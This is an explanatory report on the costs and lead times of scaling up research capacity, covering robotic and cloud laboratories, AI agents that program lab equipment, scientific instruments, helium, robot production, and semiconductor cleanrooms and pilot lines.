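A technician's 40-hour week covers only 24% of a 168-hour week, so running machines around the clock can cut costs by more than half. Raising utilization from 80% to 95% saves only another $22 a plate, but if each job takes an hour, the average wait grows from four hours to nineteen. Good scheduling can shorten the queue but not remove it. A customer with thousands of independent tests may accept the delay, but one whose experiments depend on one another has to wait again in every round, and might do better with a laboratory that is idle a fifth of the time.

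Utilization matters less when the materials are expensive. Raising utilization from 25% to 80% lowers the cost per plate by three fifths if the materials cost $50 per plate, but by only about a third if they cost $500. Smith and colleagues found that materials, not staff, dominate the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories, which is partly why they chose to make protein production cheaper.

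Ginkgo now sells experiments through its own cloud laboratory, starting at $39, according to Hoodline. It also offers five standard tests of how the body would process a possible drug for $199. Ginkgo says Western contractors charge $2,000 to $5,000 for such tests and Chinese ones $1,000 to $2,500. Ginkgo's prices may not cover its costs, though. In the second quarter of 2026, the company lost $57 million on revenue of $20 million, down 48% from a year earlier, mainly because it had cut back older programmes. It also paid $14 million, net of sublease income, for leased space it did not occupy. Nebula's robots may be cheap to run at full load, but Ginkgo still has to find enough work for them.

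### The time to automate a new experiment

After a laboratory installs robots, an automation engineer still has to program them for each new procedure. The engineer specifies every movement, sets the speed at which the robot draws up each liquid, enters the exact dimensions of the plates, and tests the procedure until it works reliably. This may take hours for a variation on a familiar protocol and weeks for an unusual one.

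If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends two weeks automating a protocol, the set-up costs $8,000. That adds $4 to the cost of each plate over 2,000 plates, but $400 over 20 plates, and a technician could probably do the work on 20 plates by hand for less. Many protocols never reach even 20 plates, because researchers often change their procedure after seeing a result. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, estimates that more than 95% of drug companies' laboratory research spending still goes on manual work, and the cost of automating such short runs helps to explain why.

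AI agents could lower the set-up cost by writing the robots' instructions. Kelly told R&D World that scientists no longer need to write code to get a robot to follow their protocol, because a language model can translate a plain description into commands. If that cuts the set-up from two weeks to one day, the extra cost per plate over twenty plates falls from $400 to $40. The protein experiment doesn't test this, because Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols and GPT-5 could only choose ingredients and amounts within them.

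*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to set up experiments on existing equipment. Agents use photographs, manuals and the instruments' software to build a digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory in which they can try out movements without breaking anything. They then refine the movements on the real robots, guided by cameras and force sensors. For one existing chemistry system, the agents built the twin and a model of its 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes. After calibration on the real equipment, the model predicted liquids' arrival times to within 1.4 seconds on journeys of five to ten minutes.

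In the main demonstration, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light hits them. It wrote and checked a program of 236 liquid-handling commands, then had a robot arm move the plate to a sealer and then to a reader, which heated it for eight hours and measured the glow. In a separate test, the agents found that another device had no holder for its vials, so they designed and printed one and used a robot arm to install it.

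People still prepared the starting solutions, approved the plan and supplied facts that the sensors could not detect, such as how deep a needle should go. Some instruments failed without reporting an error, so the agents could not tell that anything had gone wrong. Agents also repeated the same arguments to one another until a person stepped in. They were too slow to control the chemistry step by step, so Bai and colleagues had them turn each successful procedure into an ordinary program, which runs without AI unless something unexpected happens.

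Bai and colleagues have not yet measured how much engineering time this saves. The 90 minutes covers the models but excludes the physical trials that made them reliable, and robots were coordinated across several workstations only in simulation. Still, the experiment is good evidence that agents can do much of the set-up for equipment they have never used before. As agents improve, the time to automate a protocol should fall much faster than the time to deliver an instrument. But older machines may need force sensors or better software before agents can use them, which would bring back some of the hardware delay.

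### The A-Lab dispute

Faster experiments produce more results to check. In 2023, the team behind A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the products scattered X-rays. Software classified each attempt as a success or failure by comparing its X-ray pattern with the one expected from the target compound.

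Other chemists soon disputed the result. In 2024, a group that included Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave of University College London examined each product and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The computer predictions had placed each element in its own positions, so a known material could look new. The critics also found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable. The journal later published a correction to the A-Lab paper.

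The A-Lab's robots still made real samples, at a rate of more than two successes a day by the original count. The mistakes were in identifying the samples, and each identification takes an expert's time. A second A-Lab would have doubled the doubtful identifications without adding anyone to check them. A realistic estimate of throughput for this kind of work has to count verified results, and an owner who doubles the robots may also have to double the specialists or build better analysis software.

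### Public programmes

Governments have begun to spend more on robotic laboratories. The federal Genesis Mission is backing the White House's plans for autonomous laboratories with $5 billion, and the US National Science Foundation is investing about $400 million in a national network of cloud laboratories. Both figures come from Ginkgo Bioworks, which sells such laboratories. Caltech, Northwestern University and the University of Maryland have ordered systems from Ginkgo under the foundation's programme.

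$400 million would pay for three similar laboratories at M2PC's full cost of $122 million each, or eight if the universities already had suitable rooms and bought only the automation. That would be a large addition to today's autonomous laboratories, but the sum is small next to the $40 billion a year that Kelly estimates the National Institutes of Health spends on laboratory research.

The Institute of Science Tokyo has started with ten laboratory robots and plans to have 2,000, about nineteen times as many as Nebula. At AMP2's and M2PC's prices per robot, 2,000 robots would cost between $670 million and $970 million. A government could afford that, but the institute would also need enough experiments to keep the robots busy, and manufacturers would have to supply the arms and instruments.

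## Scientific instruments, consumables and robot parts

Manufacturers build most expensive scientific instruments to order, so nobody could fill a tenfold order from stock. A buyer can usually get one more liquid handler in a few months. But making ten times the usual number of top electron microscopes would require new assembly halls and more of the electron sources and detectors that only a handful of companies make. It would also require more assemblers, who learn to align a microscope by working beside someone who already can, and more engineers to install the machines at customers' sites.

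The entries below for mass spectrometers, sequencers and liquid handlers are rough, because makers quote price and delivery order by order.

| Instrument | Price | Order to first use | Site | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryo-electron microscope | $4–7 million | 12–18 months | Quiet room with steady temperature and no stray magnetic fields | Thermo Fisher, JEOL |
| Ultrahigh-field NMR magnet | About $20 million | Years | Strong floor, high ceiling, liquid helium | Bruker |
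| Mass spectrometer | $200,000 to over $1 million | 3–6 months | Ordinary laboratory with gas supply and exhaust | Thermo Fisher, Bruker, Waters, Sciex, Agilent |
| High-output DNA sequencer | About $1 million | 2–4 months | Ordinary laboratory with data storage | Illumina, MGI |
| Liquid handler | $40,000–100,000 | 2–4 months | Bench and power | Hamilton, Tecan, Beckman Coulter |
| Synchrotron | About $900 million | 9 years | Its own building, over 200 metres across | None: each is a separate project |

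A synchrotron is a ring in which fast electrons give off intense X-rays. The table's figures are for NSLS-II, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. The Department of Energy approved the need for it in 2005 and started construction in 2009, and the ring produced its first X-rays in October 2014. The project cost $912 million. The ring has room for about sixty experimental stations. Adding a station to an existing ring is therefore a much quicker way to make room for more X-ray experiments than building another ring.

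### Cryo-electron microscopes

A cryo-electron microscope uses a beam of electrons to take pictures of flash-frozen proteins, and software combines thousands of them into a three-dimensional structure. Thermo Fisher's top model, the Krios, costs $5–7 million, and the total often passes $10 million once a university adds renovation, a service contract and staff, according to NIH's *A New Cryo-Transmission Electron Microscope at Thomas Jefferson University* (2022). KU Medical Center paid $4 million for a mid-range Glacios.

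Thermo Fisher needs nine months to a year to build a cryo-electron microscope, and customers commonly spend just as long renovating the room for it, the company's Jeff Lengyel told Buntz (2026) in *How Thermo Fisher's Glacios 3 aims to broaden access to cryo-EM*. The two jobs overlap, but the whole process can still take a year and a half.

*A cost-effective 200 kV cryo-EM core facility* (Gauvin, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) describes how Montana State University renovated a room for its microscope. Builders removed the room's ventilation, wiring and lights, because alternating currents bend the electron beam. They put up sound-deadening wallboard and rebuilt the ventilation to keep the temperature nearly constant. Some interference remained, so the university installed cables that generate an opposing magnetic field. The microscope, camera, other equipment and three years of service together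 cost $3.46 million, not counting the renovation.

Duke University chose a smaller and cheaper model, but it still waited eight months after delivery to have it ready. Pathirage, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated workflow for structural virology with a 100 keV electron microscope*, report that the machine reached the university's warehouse in January 2023. Engineers began to install it on 8 May and signed it off on 6 September. At four months per microscope, a team could install three a year, so a hundred extra microscopes in one year would need more than thirty extra teams. Operators are easier to find, since new users at Duke can run the microscope alone after about a month of regular practice.

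Thermo Fisher now sells a Glacios with built-in insulation and vibration damping. The company says this would have made renovation unnecessary at 80% to 95% of the sites it surveyed over the past decade. If so, most buyers would wait mainly for the microscope to be built, and only a bigger factory or a stock of finished machines would shorten that wait. Simpler designs might lower the cost and let manufacturers build more microscopes. *Structure determination by cryoEM at 100 keV* describes a prototype and concludes that such a microscope could cost a tenth as much as current models.

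Better use of existing microscopes would add capacity sooner than any new factory could. Gauvin and colleagues cite an analysis that found mid-range microscopes heavily underused. Pathirage and colleagues say that access to the top machines falls far short of demand, but users at Montana State wait only a few days to two weeks. The mid-range microscope there takes 6,000 to 10,000 images a day, while a national centre in the same region lists 2,000 to 18,000 for its top-end Krios machines. The top machines are still better for thick samples.

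### High-field NMR magnets

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) instruments measure how atomic nuclei in a strong magnetic field respond to radio waves, which reveals a molecule's structure and motion. Makers rate the magnets by the frequency at which hydrogen nuclei respond. Most chemistry departments own instruments of 400 to 600 megahertz. The strongest commercial ones reach 1.2 gigahertz, and only Bruker sells them.

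Several European laboratories had ordered 1.2-gigahertz instruments by 2013, but Bruker was still developing the magnet and did not make them available until 2020, according to the National Academies' *Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopies* (2024). By 2024, customers worldwide had installed or ordered at least 14. Even if Bruker had delivered all 14 in those four years, its rate would have been three or four a year, and 140 more would take forty years at that rate. The slow pace partly reflects weak demand, because few laboratories can find $20 million for an instrument. The National Academies attribute the American shortage to a lack of federal funding.

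To fill more orders, Bruker would have to wind more coils. Each magnet consists of nested sections made from three different superconducting materials (Bruker's *NMR Instruments*). Installing an instrument is quicker than making the magnet. RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, had a 1.0-gigahertz instrument installed and accepted in less than two months, NS Medical Devices reported from a company announcement. However, the building has to be ready. The University of Georgia built a hatch into its laboratory roof, and a crane lowered the ten-ton magnet through it (University of Georgia's *UGA installs one of country's most powerful NMR spectrometers*).

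### Pipette tips and reagents

A laboratory with enough instruments can still run out of consumables. Liquid handlers pick up a fresh plastic tip for almost every transfer, so that one sample does not contaminate the next. In 2020 and 2021, Covid testing used so many tips that other laboratories waited months for theirs. A winter storm in Texas worsened the shortage in February 2021 by shutting plants that produce polypropylene, the plastic in the tips. Other plastics factories could not easily start making tips, because a robot will miss or drop one that is slightly bent, and making the precise moulds takes months.

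In September 2021, the US Defense Department awarded the pipette-tip maker Mettler-Toledo Rainin $35.8 million to add capacity for 70 million tips a month by January 2023. The expansion was due to take 16 months, even with government money and an emergency to speed it up. A workcell that processes fifty 96-well plates a day, with four transfers into each well, uses 19,200 tips a day. A hundred such workcells would use about 58 million a month, most of what the new lines could make. Acoustic dispensers need no tips, so a laboratory that can switch to them depends less on the tip supply.

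Reagents ran short too, especially the kits that extract a virus's genetic material from a swab. Qiagen, a leading maker, said in March 2020 that it would raise its monthly output from kits for 1.5 million tests to 6.5 million by the end of April and 20 million by the end of the year. It planned to achieve the first increase by running existing production lines around the clock. Makers of simple consumables can probably multiply their output several times within a year, but a laboratory that suddenly expands tenfold is likely to face a shortage first.

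### Helium

Helium is a harder limit, because producers obtain it mainly as a by-product of natural gas and cannot raise output just because laboratories want more. NMR magnets need liquid helium to stay superconducting. Qatar supplied about 30% of the world's helium until early 2026, when the war with Iran shut Qatar's gas plants and nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz. By April, suppliers were rationing helium and gave researchers low priority, behind chipmakers and hospitals (Physics Today, *Helium users brace as shortages begin*, 2026).

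UConn Health, in Connecticut, had just bought a second-hand NMR instrument that needs about 2,000 litres of helium to cool down when its helium supplier suspended the contract. The replacement helium cost twice as much. Northwestern University was paying a little over $31.70 a litre that spring, or about $63,000 for 2,000 litres. The owner of a multimillion-dollar magnet can afford even several times that, so the larger danger is that no supplier will deliver. In Japan, laboratories without helium recycling equipment had already begun to shut down instruments.

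The helium shortage continued into November, when about 30% of world supply was still missing (Marketplace, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East supply squeeze*, 2026). Russia has also curbed exports, and in October the United States declared helium a critical material (Euronews, *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze*, 2026). Spot prices had tripled by then (CBS News, *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*, 2026).

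Research used about 10% of the world's helium in 2025. Ten times as much research of the same kind would need as much helium as the world uses now, unless laboratories recycled it. Many already do, and the physics department at the University of California, Los Angeles, buys a small fraction of what it would have bought five or ten years ago. But recycling equipment is expensive, and its vibrations can disturb high-field NMR measurements.

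### Epoch AI's study of robot production

Robots themselves are easier to make in large numbers. For the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, asked how fast output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They started with production in 2025:

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
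| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the machines for research or publicity. They looked at earlier emergencies to estimate the effect of a sudden rise in demand. The growth columns below show the factor by which annual output grew each year, and the last column is the second figure divided by the first.

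| Product | Growth before | Growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

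They use a ratio of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out rubber at one end and drones at the other. Output of quadruped robots would then double every 5 to 8 months, and output of mature types every 10 to 16. Output of robot arms has grown so slowly that the same calculation for arms alone gives a doubling time of about 10 to 20 months. Robot output might grow faster than in the wartime cases, because demand for robots that replace manual labour might exceed anything in the table. It might also grow more slowly, because wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks.

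Output can't rise far above the trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière take 6 to 9 months as the best case in China, where 10 to 12 months is usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though converting a car plant can take as little as 6 to 10 months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 workers to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

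Of the parts, precision reducers come closest to limiting robot production. A reducer is a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid design in the study needs six, so current supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, thirty times the 2025 output, if nobody else bought any reducers. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many. Makers can expand production because reducers need neither cleanrooms nor chip-like precision. Denain and Rivière expect supply to quadruple by 2030 on current plans and think a 10- to 30-fold rise is plausible in an emergency.

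One forecast is that if demand took off at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Growth at historical rates would give 10 to 30 million, but the forecast is lower because it accounts for limits on parts and factories.

These estimates assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière leave out superintelligent planners and mostly set aside robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first large waves of production. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make expansion 2 to 10 times faster than in the past. Models of self-replicating robot factories project even faster expansion.

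### From robots to laboratory equipment

The supply of robot arms should not delay new laboratories, because laboratories need so few of them. The 2,000 robots that the Institute of Science Tokyo wants equal 0.35% of the arms the world made in 2025. If each arm has six joints, each with a strain wave reducer (a compact gear common in small arms), the 2,000 robots would use 12,000 of the 12 million such reducers made each year. A boom in humanoid robots could still raise prices, because they use the same reducers.

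These growth rates apply less well to instruments. Car makers can't convert idle plants to make electron microscopes, and microscope makers sell too few to justify the automated lines that make cars cheap. Some parts, including the detector chips in microscope cameras, also have to be made in cleanrooms. Suppose a company makes 100 microscopes a year and receives an order for 1,000. At constant output, it would need ten years to fill the order, even with no other customers. If its output grew from the second year on as fast as artillery shell production did, it would need just under four years. At the growth rate of American fighter plane production, it would need just under three. Either rate would be hard for an instrument maker to match.

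### DNA sequencing, 1998–2000

Sequencing machines multiplied faster than that during the race to read the human genome. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the parent company of the leading sequencer maker announced a company, later called Celera, to compete with the public Human Genome Project. Celera reported in 2001 that it had 300 of the maker's new model, the ABI 3700, which cost about $300,000 each. It practised on fruit fly DNA and began on human DNA in September 1999, 16 months after the announcement. By June 2000 it had collected 27 million usable stretches of sequence.

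The public project also bought machines, some from the same maker, and spread them over twenty centres in six countries. The Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts alone installed more than a hundred ABI 3700s. In about 15 months, the public sequence went from covering about 10% of the genome to more than 90%. By June 2000 the centres together were reading over 1,000 DNA letters a second, day and night.

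Output lagged behind the installation of machines. Celera's laboratory could process 175,000 stretches of DNA a day, but it produced 27 million usable ones over the nine months, an average of 96,000 a day, or 55% of capacity. Some of the growth in output came from better machines rather than more of them. Technicians had to prepare a slab of gel for every run of the older model, whereas the ABI 3700 refilled itself and could run almost unattended.

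Conditions were also unusually favourable. Celera's parent company made the sequencers, the design was ready for production, and both projects could use ordinary laboratory rooms. Most importantly, almost none of the sequencing had to wait for earlier results, because software put the stretches in order only afterwards, so each additional sequencer shortened the job. A tenfold expansion within two years is therefore realistic for an instrument that a factory already makes in the hundreds, provided the experiments are independent. It is much less likely for ultrahigh-field NMR magnets, because only a few are sold worldwide each year.

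## Cleanrooms and semiconductor pilot lines

Celera could put its sequencers in ordinary laboratory rooms, but tools for making advanced chips need a cleanroom, because a dust particle a thousandth of a millimetre wide can cover dozens of wires on a chip. The room is expensive, and the tools usually cost several times as much. Developing a working process may then take longer than building the facility.

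### How a cleanroom works

Fans push air down through filters in the ceiling, past the people and machines, and out through openings in or near the floor. They then send most of it round again. A standard high-efficiency filter catches at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, about the hardest size to stop. (A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre.)

Filters clean only the incoming air, while the people and machines inside keep shedding particles. If they release G particles a minute and the fans supply Q cubic metres of filtered air a minute, the air ends up with about G ÷ Q particles per cubic metre. Making the air ten times cleaner takes ten times as much filtered air or a tenth of the shedding, which is why staff wear hooded suits. Operators also keep each room at a slightly higher pressure than the less clean room next door (10 to 15 pascals, about the pressure under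 a millimetre of water), so that air flows outward when someone opens a door.

The international standard, ISO 14644-1, classifies cleanrooms by the concentration of particles in their air. A room of class N may hold at most 10^N × (0.1 ÷ D)^2.08 particles of D micrometres or larger per cubic metre, so each lower class allows a tenth as many. The table applies these limits to a room of 100 square metres with a three-metre ceiling. The air change rates are typical design values, and the fan power assumes 300 pascals of resistance and 50% fan efficiency.

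| ISO class | Particles of 0.5 micrometres or more allowed per cubic metre | Air changes per hour | Filtered air per hour | Fan power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,520,000 | 20 | 6,000 m³ | 1 kW |
| 7 | 352,000 | 60 | 18,000 m³ | 3 kW |
| 6 | 35,200 | 150 | 45,000 m³ | 7.5 kW |
| 5 | 3,520 | 400 | 120,000 m³ | 20 kW |

Airflow rises twentyfold from class 8 to class 5, but the permitted number of particles falls a thousandfold, which more air alone cannot achieve. In a class 5 room the air moves straight down at about a third of a metre per second and carries particles away before they spread. This requires filters over most of the ceiling and usually a perforated floor, with space above and below for the air to return. The owner therefore pays for a much taller building, bigger fans, and chillers to remove the fans' heat. At 20 kW per 100 square metres, the fans alone would need 8 megawatts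 in the 40,000-square-metre cleanroom of a very large chip factory.

Chipmakers limit this cost by maintaining the highest grade of air only around the wafers, the thin silicon discs on which they make many chips at once. Wafers travel between tools in sealed carriers.

### Costs of the shell and the tools

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a building for its nanofabrication centre, MIT.nano, in 2014 and opened it in October 2018, before installing all the instruments. The project cost $400 million. The non-profit NY Creates is finishing NanoFab Reflection, a building for industrial chip research at its Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State. Construction Equipment Guide's *Construction Cost Increases on Albany, N.Y.'s New, Innovative NanoTech Microchip Plant* (2025) reports that the contract rose from $550 million in early 2024 to $614 million, for a project that includes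 a 900-car garage.

The best figures for a full-scale factory, or fab, come from Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 fabs. According to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, he told an industry conference that a fab now costs more than $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the building.

| | MIT.nano | NanoFab Reflection | Large production fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total floor area | 214,000 sq ft | 310,000 sq ft | – |
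| Cleanroom | – | 50,000 sq ft | 430,000 sq ft |
| Cost of the building | $400 million | $614 million | $4–6 billion |
| Cost per sq ft of floor | $1,870 | $1,980 | – |
| Cost per sq ft of cleanroom | – | $12,300 | $9,300–14,000 |

Both research buildings cost about twice as much per square foot as the robotic laboratory M2PC in Richland. The Albany building costs about as much per square foot of cleanroom as a production fab, so a pilot line is cheaper than a fab mainly because it is smaller.

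The shell of a new fab, meaning the building without its production tools, makes up 20% to 40% of the capital cost, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Blaschitz's figures fall in the lower half of that range. His example fab has 2,000 tools, which at $15 billion would average $7.5 million each. Each tool has about 50 connections for power, gases, water and exhaust, or about 100,000 in all, so fitters still have a lot of work after the walls are up.

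Because tools account for most of a fab's cost, higher American construction costs raise the total only modestly. Blaschitz says that construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, but that the tools cost about the same. If an American fab costs $5 billion for the shell and $15 billion for the tools, a Taiwanese one would cost $2.5 billion plus $15 billion, making the American fab 14% more expensive overall.

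### How long chip factories take

VerWey's study, the standard historical baseline, covers about 635 greenfield fabs (those built on new sites) from 1990 to 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The last column covers only fabs that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month.

| Region | All fabs, days | Largest fabs, days |
|---|---|---|
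| Japan | 584 | 666 |
| South Korea | 620 | 664 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 731 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | – |
| China | 701 | 655 |
| Americas | 736 | – |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 720 |

Size made surprisingly little difference. The largest fabs took 14% longer than average in Japan but 7% less in China.

The average time to build an American fab rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new projects fell from 55 to 22. Over the same decades, the number of projects in China rose from 14 to 95, and the average build time there fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Permits, which VerWey partly blames for the American slowdown, can explain only part of it, because his count starts with construction, after companies have obtained many of their permits. Lost experience is at least as plausible a cause. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* notes that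 few American builders have the expertise these projects need.

The averages exclude the planning before construction. They also exclude extensions to existing fabs, which are common and probably quicker to build. VerWey counted only fabs that had begun production by December 2020, so the slowest projects of the 2010s are missing and the real average for that decade was probably higher.

Exyte's estimates include planning. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives the breakdown:

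| Region | Months before construction | Months of construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |

These are one company's typical values, not measured averages. Eight of the 19 extra months in the United States come before construction, when engineers design the plant and authorities consider air permits and other applications. The other 11 come from slower building. Taiwanese crews work around the clock, and Blaschitz says they have built so many fabs that they can work from much less detailed drawings.

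Recent projects have mostly been slower than the historical averages. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began building its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in April 2022 and started volume production there in December 2024, after 32 months, compared with VerWey's Japanese average of 19. TSMC's first fab in Arizona took about three and a half years, from spring 2021 to late 2024, a year longer than the American average for the 2010s. These two fabs are a small sample, and TSMC had never built a fab in Japan before, while its earlier American one, in Washington State, had started production in 1998. In New York State, Micron announced a memory-chip factory in 2022, broke ground in January 2026 and expects the first wafers in 2030, according to *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026).

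Putting up a building's frame takes less time than finishing the building. *From first pile to highest point in 142 days* (Brouwers, 2026) reports that a Dutch pilot plant for photonic chips, which process light instead of electric current, reached its full height 142 days after builders drove the first pile, and that they were due to start on the cleanrooms a month later. In Albany, ironworkers placed the last beam in December 2025 (Construction Owners, *Albany NanoTech Milestone Reached*, 2025), but the builders will not finish until early 2027.

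Labour would limit rapid expansion more for full-scale fabs than for pilot lines. Blaschitz estimates that building a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. Finishing one in two years would take 7,500 to 10,000 people, each working 2,000 hours a year. Albany's building costs about an eighth as much as a large fab, so eight pilot lines of that size would need roughly the same workforce as one large fab.

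### Lithography scanners

In lithography, a scanner uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a wafer. The smallest feature it can print is roughly k × λ ÷ NA, where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good conditions. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Standard EUV scanners have an NA of 0.33 and can print features of about 12 nanometres. The new High-NA models have an NA of 0.55 and can print features of about 7 nanometres.

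Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners. Intel's High-NA scanner cost $380 million, according to Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*. The one in Albany cost about $400 million, nearly two thirds as much as the building that houses it. The machine weighs more than 200 tons and travels in 250 crates on five cargo planes, according to NY Creates' *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Center*.

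Chipmakers usually wait more than a year for an EUV scanner and six to twelve months for tools that deposit, etch or clean layers. They wait longer in a boom such as the present one. ASML's scanner output is limited by how many optical systems the German company Zeiss can make. Zeiss is expanding, but James (2026) reports in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* that the first new building at its Oberkochen site opened four years after groundbreaking. ASML sells a few dozen EUV scanners a year, only a small share of them High-NA. Ten new pilot lines with one High-NA scanner each would probably need a large part of a year's High-NA output and would have to compete with chipmakers for it.

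Installation takes months, and reaching production after that can take years. Hess (2026) reports in *Albany NanoTech Complex acquires ASML High NA EUV tools for chip research* that parts of Albany's scanner had arrived by 22 July 2026. The first wafers went through it about four months later. Intel, the first chipmaker to install a High-NA scanner, had finished installing it by April 2024 but did not confirm until July 2026 that it was using the machine on chips for sale. A research line can start much earlier, because researchers can learn from wafers that can't be sold.

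### Three pilot lines

Public money has paid for much of the three best-known recent pilot lines. Times in the table run from the public announcement or formal start of each project, so they exclude earlier negotiations.

| | Albany High-NA EUV centre | NanoIC, Belgium | Rapidus, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | December 2023 | May 2024 | November 2022 |
| Budget | $10 billion | €2.5 billion | ¥4.2 trillion, including first production |
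| Opening | November 2026 | February 2026 | April 2025 |
| Months | 35 | 21 | 29 |

**Albany.** The state is providing $1 billion, and companies including IBM and Micron are providing $9 billion. According to NY Creates, staff had begun installing the first major tool, which coats wafers with light-sensitive material, by April 2026, before the building was finished. *Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs* (2026) reports that the centre opened on 30 November, when the scanner still needed a few more days of qualification. If NY Creates had waited for the whole building, it would have lost at least a month or two, and probably more, because installing the scanner alone took months.

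**NanoIC.** The Belgian research institute imec runs this pilot line in Leuven for companies and universities that want to test chips beyond today's most advanced generation. European and Flemish public funds cover €1.4 billion and industry €1.1 billion. It opened faster than the other two largely because imec already had a large cleanroom, tools and experienced staff. Extending a working facility saved more time than any construction method is likely to, as it did for AMP2, the robotic workcell in Richland.

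Japan is trying something harder with Rapidus, a new company that will make 2-nanometre chips, the most advanced generation now in volume production. ("2-nanometre" no longer refers to the size of any part of the chip.) Rapidus broke ground in Hokkaido, in northern Japan, in September 2023 and started the pilot line 19 months later, which matches Exyte's figure for a whole project in Taiwan. It did so partly by starting construction before it had finished choosing the basic process and equipment. Semiconductor Digest reports that those choices were complete only in the year to March 2025.

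Rapidus's pilot line made its first prototype in July 2025, three months after starting work with EUV, but the company's president did not disclose how many of the chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025). The trade site Design & Reuse reports that by March 2026 Rapidus had given early customers a preliminary process design kit, the set of rules and models that engineers need to design chips for a particular line. Rapidus plans to start production between October 2027 and March 2028 at 6,000 wafers a month and to reach about 25,000 a month one year later, according to DIGITIMES.

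In December 2026 Rapidus announced that its high-performance AI chips would not enter production until the year ending March 2029 or later, according to 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. Customers had asked for better performance, so Rapidus has to rework the chips' design kit. 凤凰网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), which draws on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, adds that the chips' built-in memory cells are improving more slowly than planned and that Rapidus still has trouble with the methods needed for stable production.

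None of these causes is a late building or a missing tool, and a second identical line would have the same immature process. For many years Intel could open new fabs by copying a proven line in every detail, but Rapidus has no proven line to copy. Its engineers learned the basic technology from IBM, partly in Albany, and must turn it into a process that works thousands of times in a row.

In the plan of Japan's economy ministry, METI, for the chipmaker Rapidus, research and development for the 2-nanometre generation costs about ¥2.6 trillion and the first production capacity about ¥1.6 trillion. Private investors had put in ¥167.6 billion by February 2026, according to METI (2026). TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) reports that the state had provided ¥2.6 trillion in total by June.

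Large AI chips are also harder to make than small ones because a larger chip is more likely to contain a fatal defect. If a wafer has D fatal defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, the yield, or share of chips that work, is about e^(−A × D) for chips of A square centimetres. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61% of one-square-centimetre chips would work but only 2% of eight-square-centimetre ones. Rapidus can therefore sell small chips from a line whose defect rate is still too high for large ones. Nikkei notes that TSMC also starts each generation with the easier products.

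### A wafer's route through the line

An advanced chip has dozens of patterned layers. For each one, tools deposit a material, coat it, print the pattern, etch it, clean the wafer and measure the result. Finishing a wafer takes a thousand or more steps, one after another. A common rule of thumb is a day to a day and a half per layer, so a wafer with 75 layers takes roughly three months.

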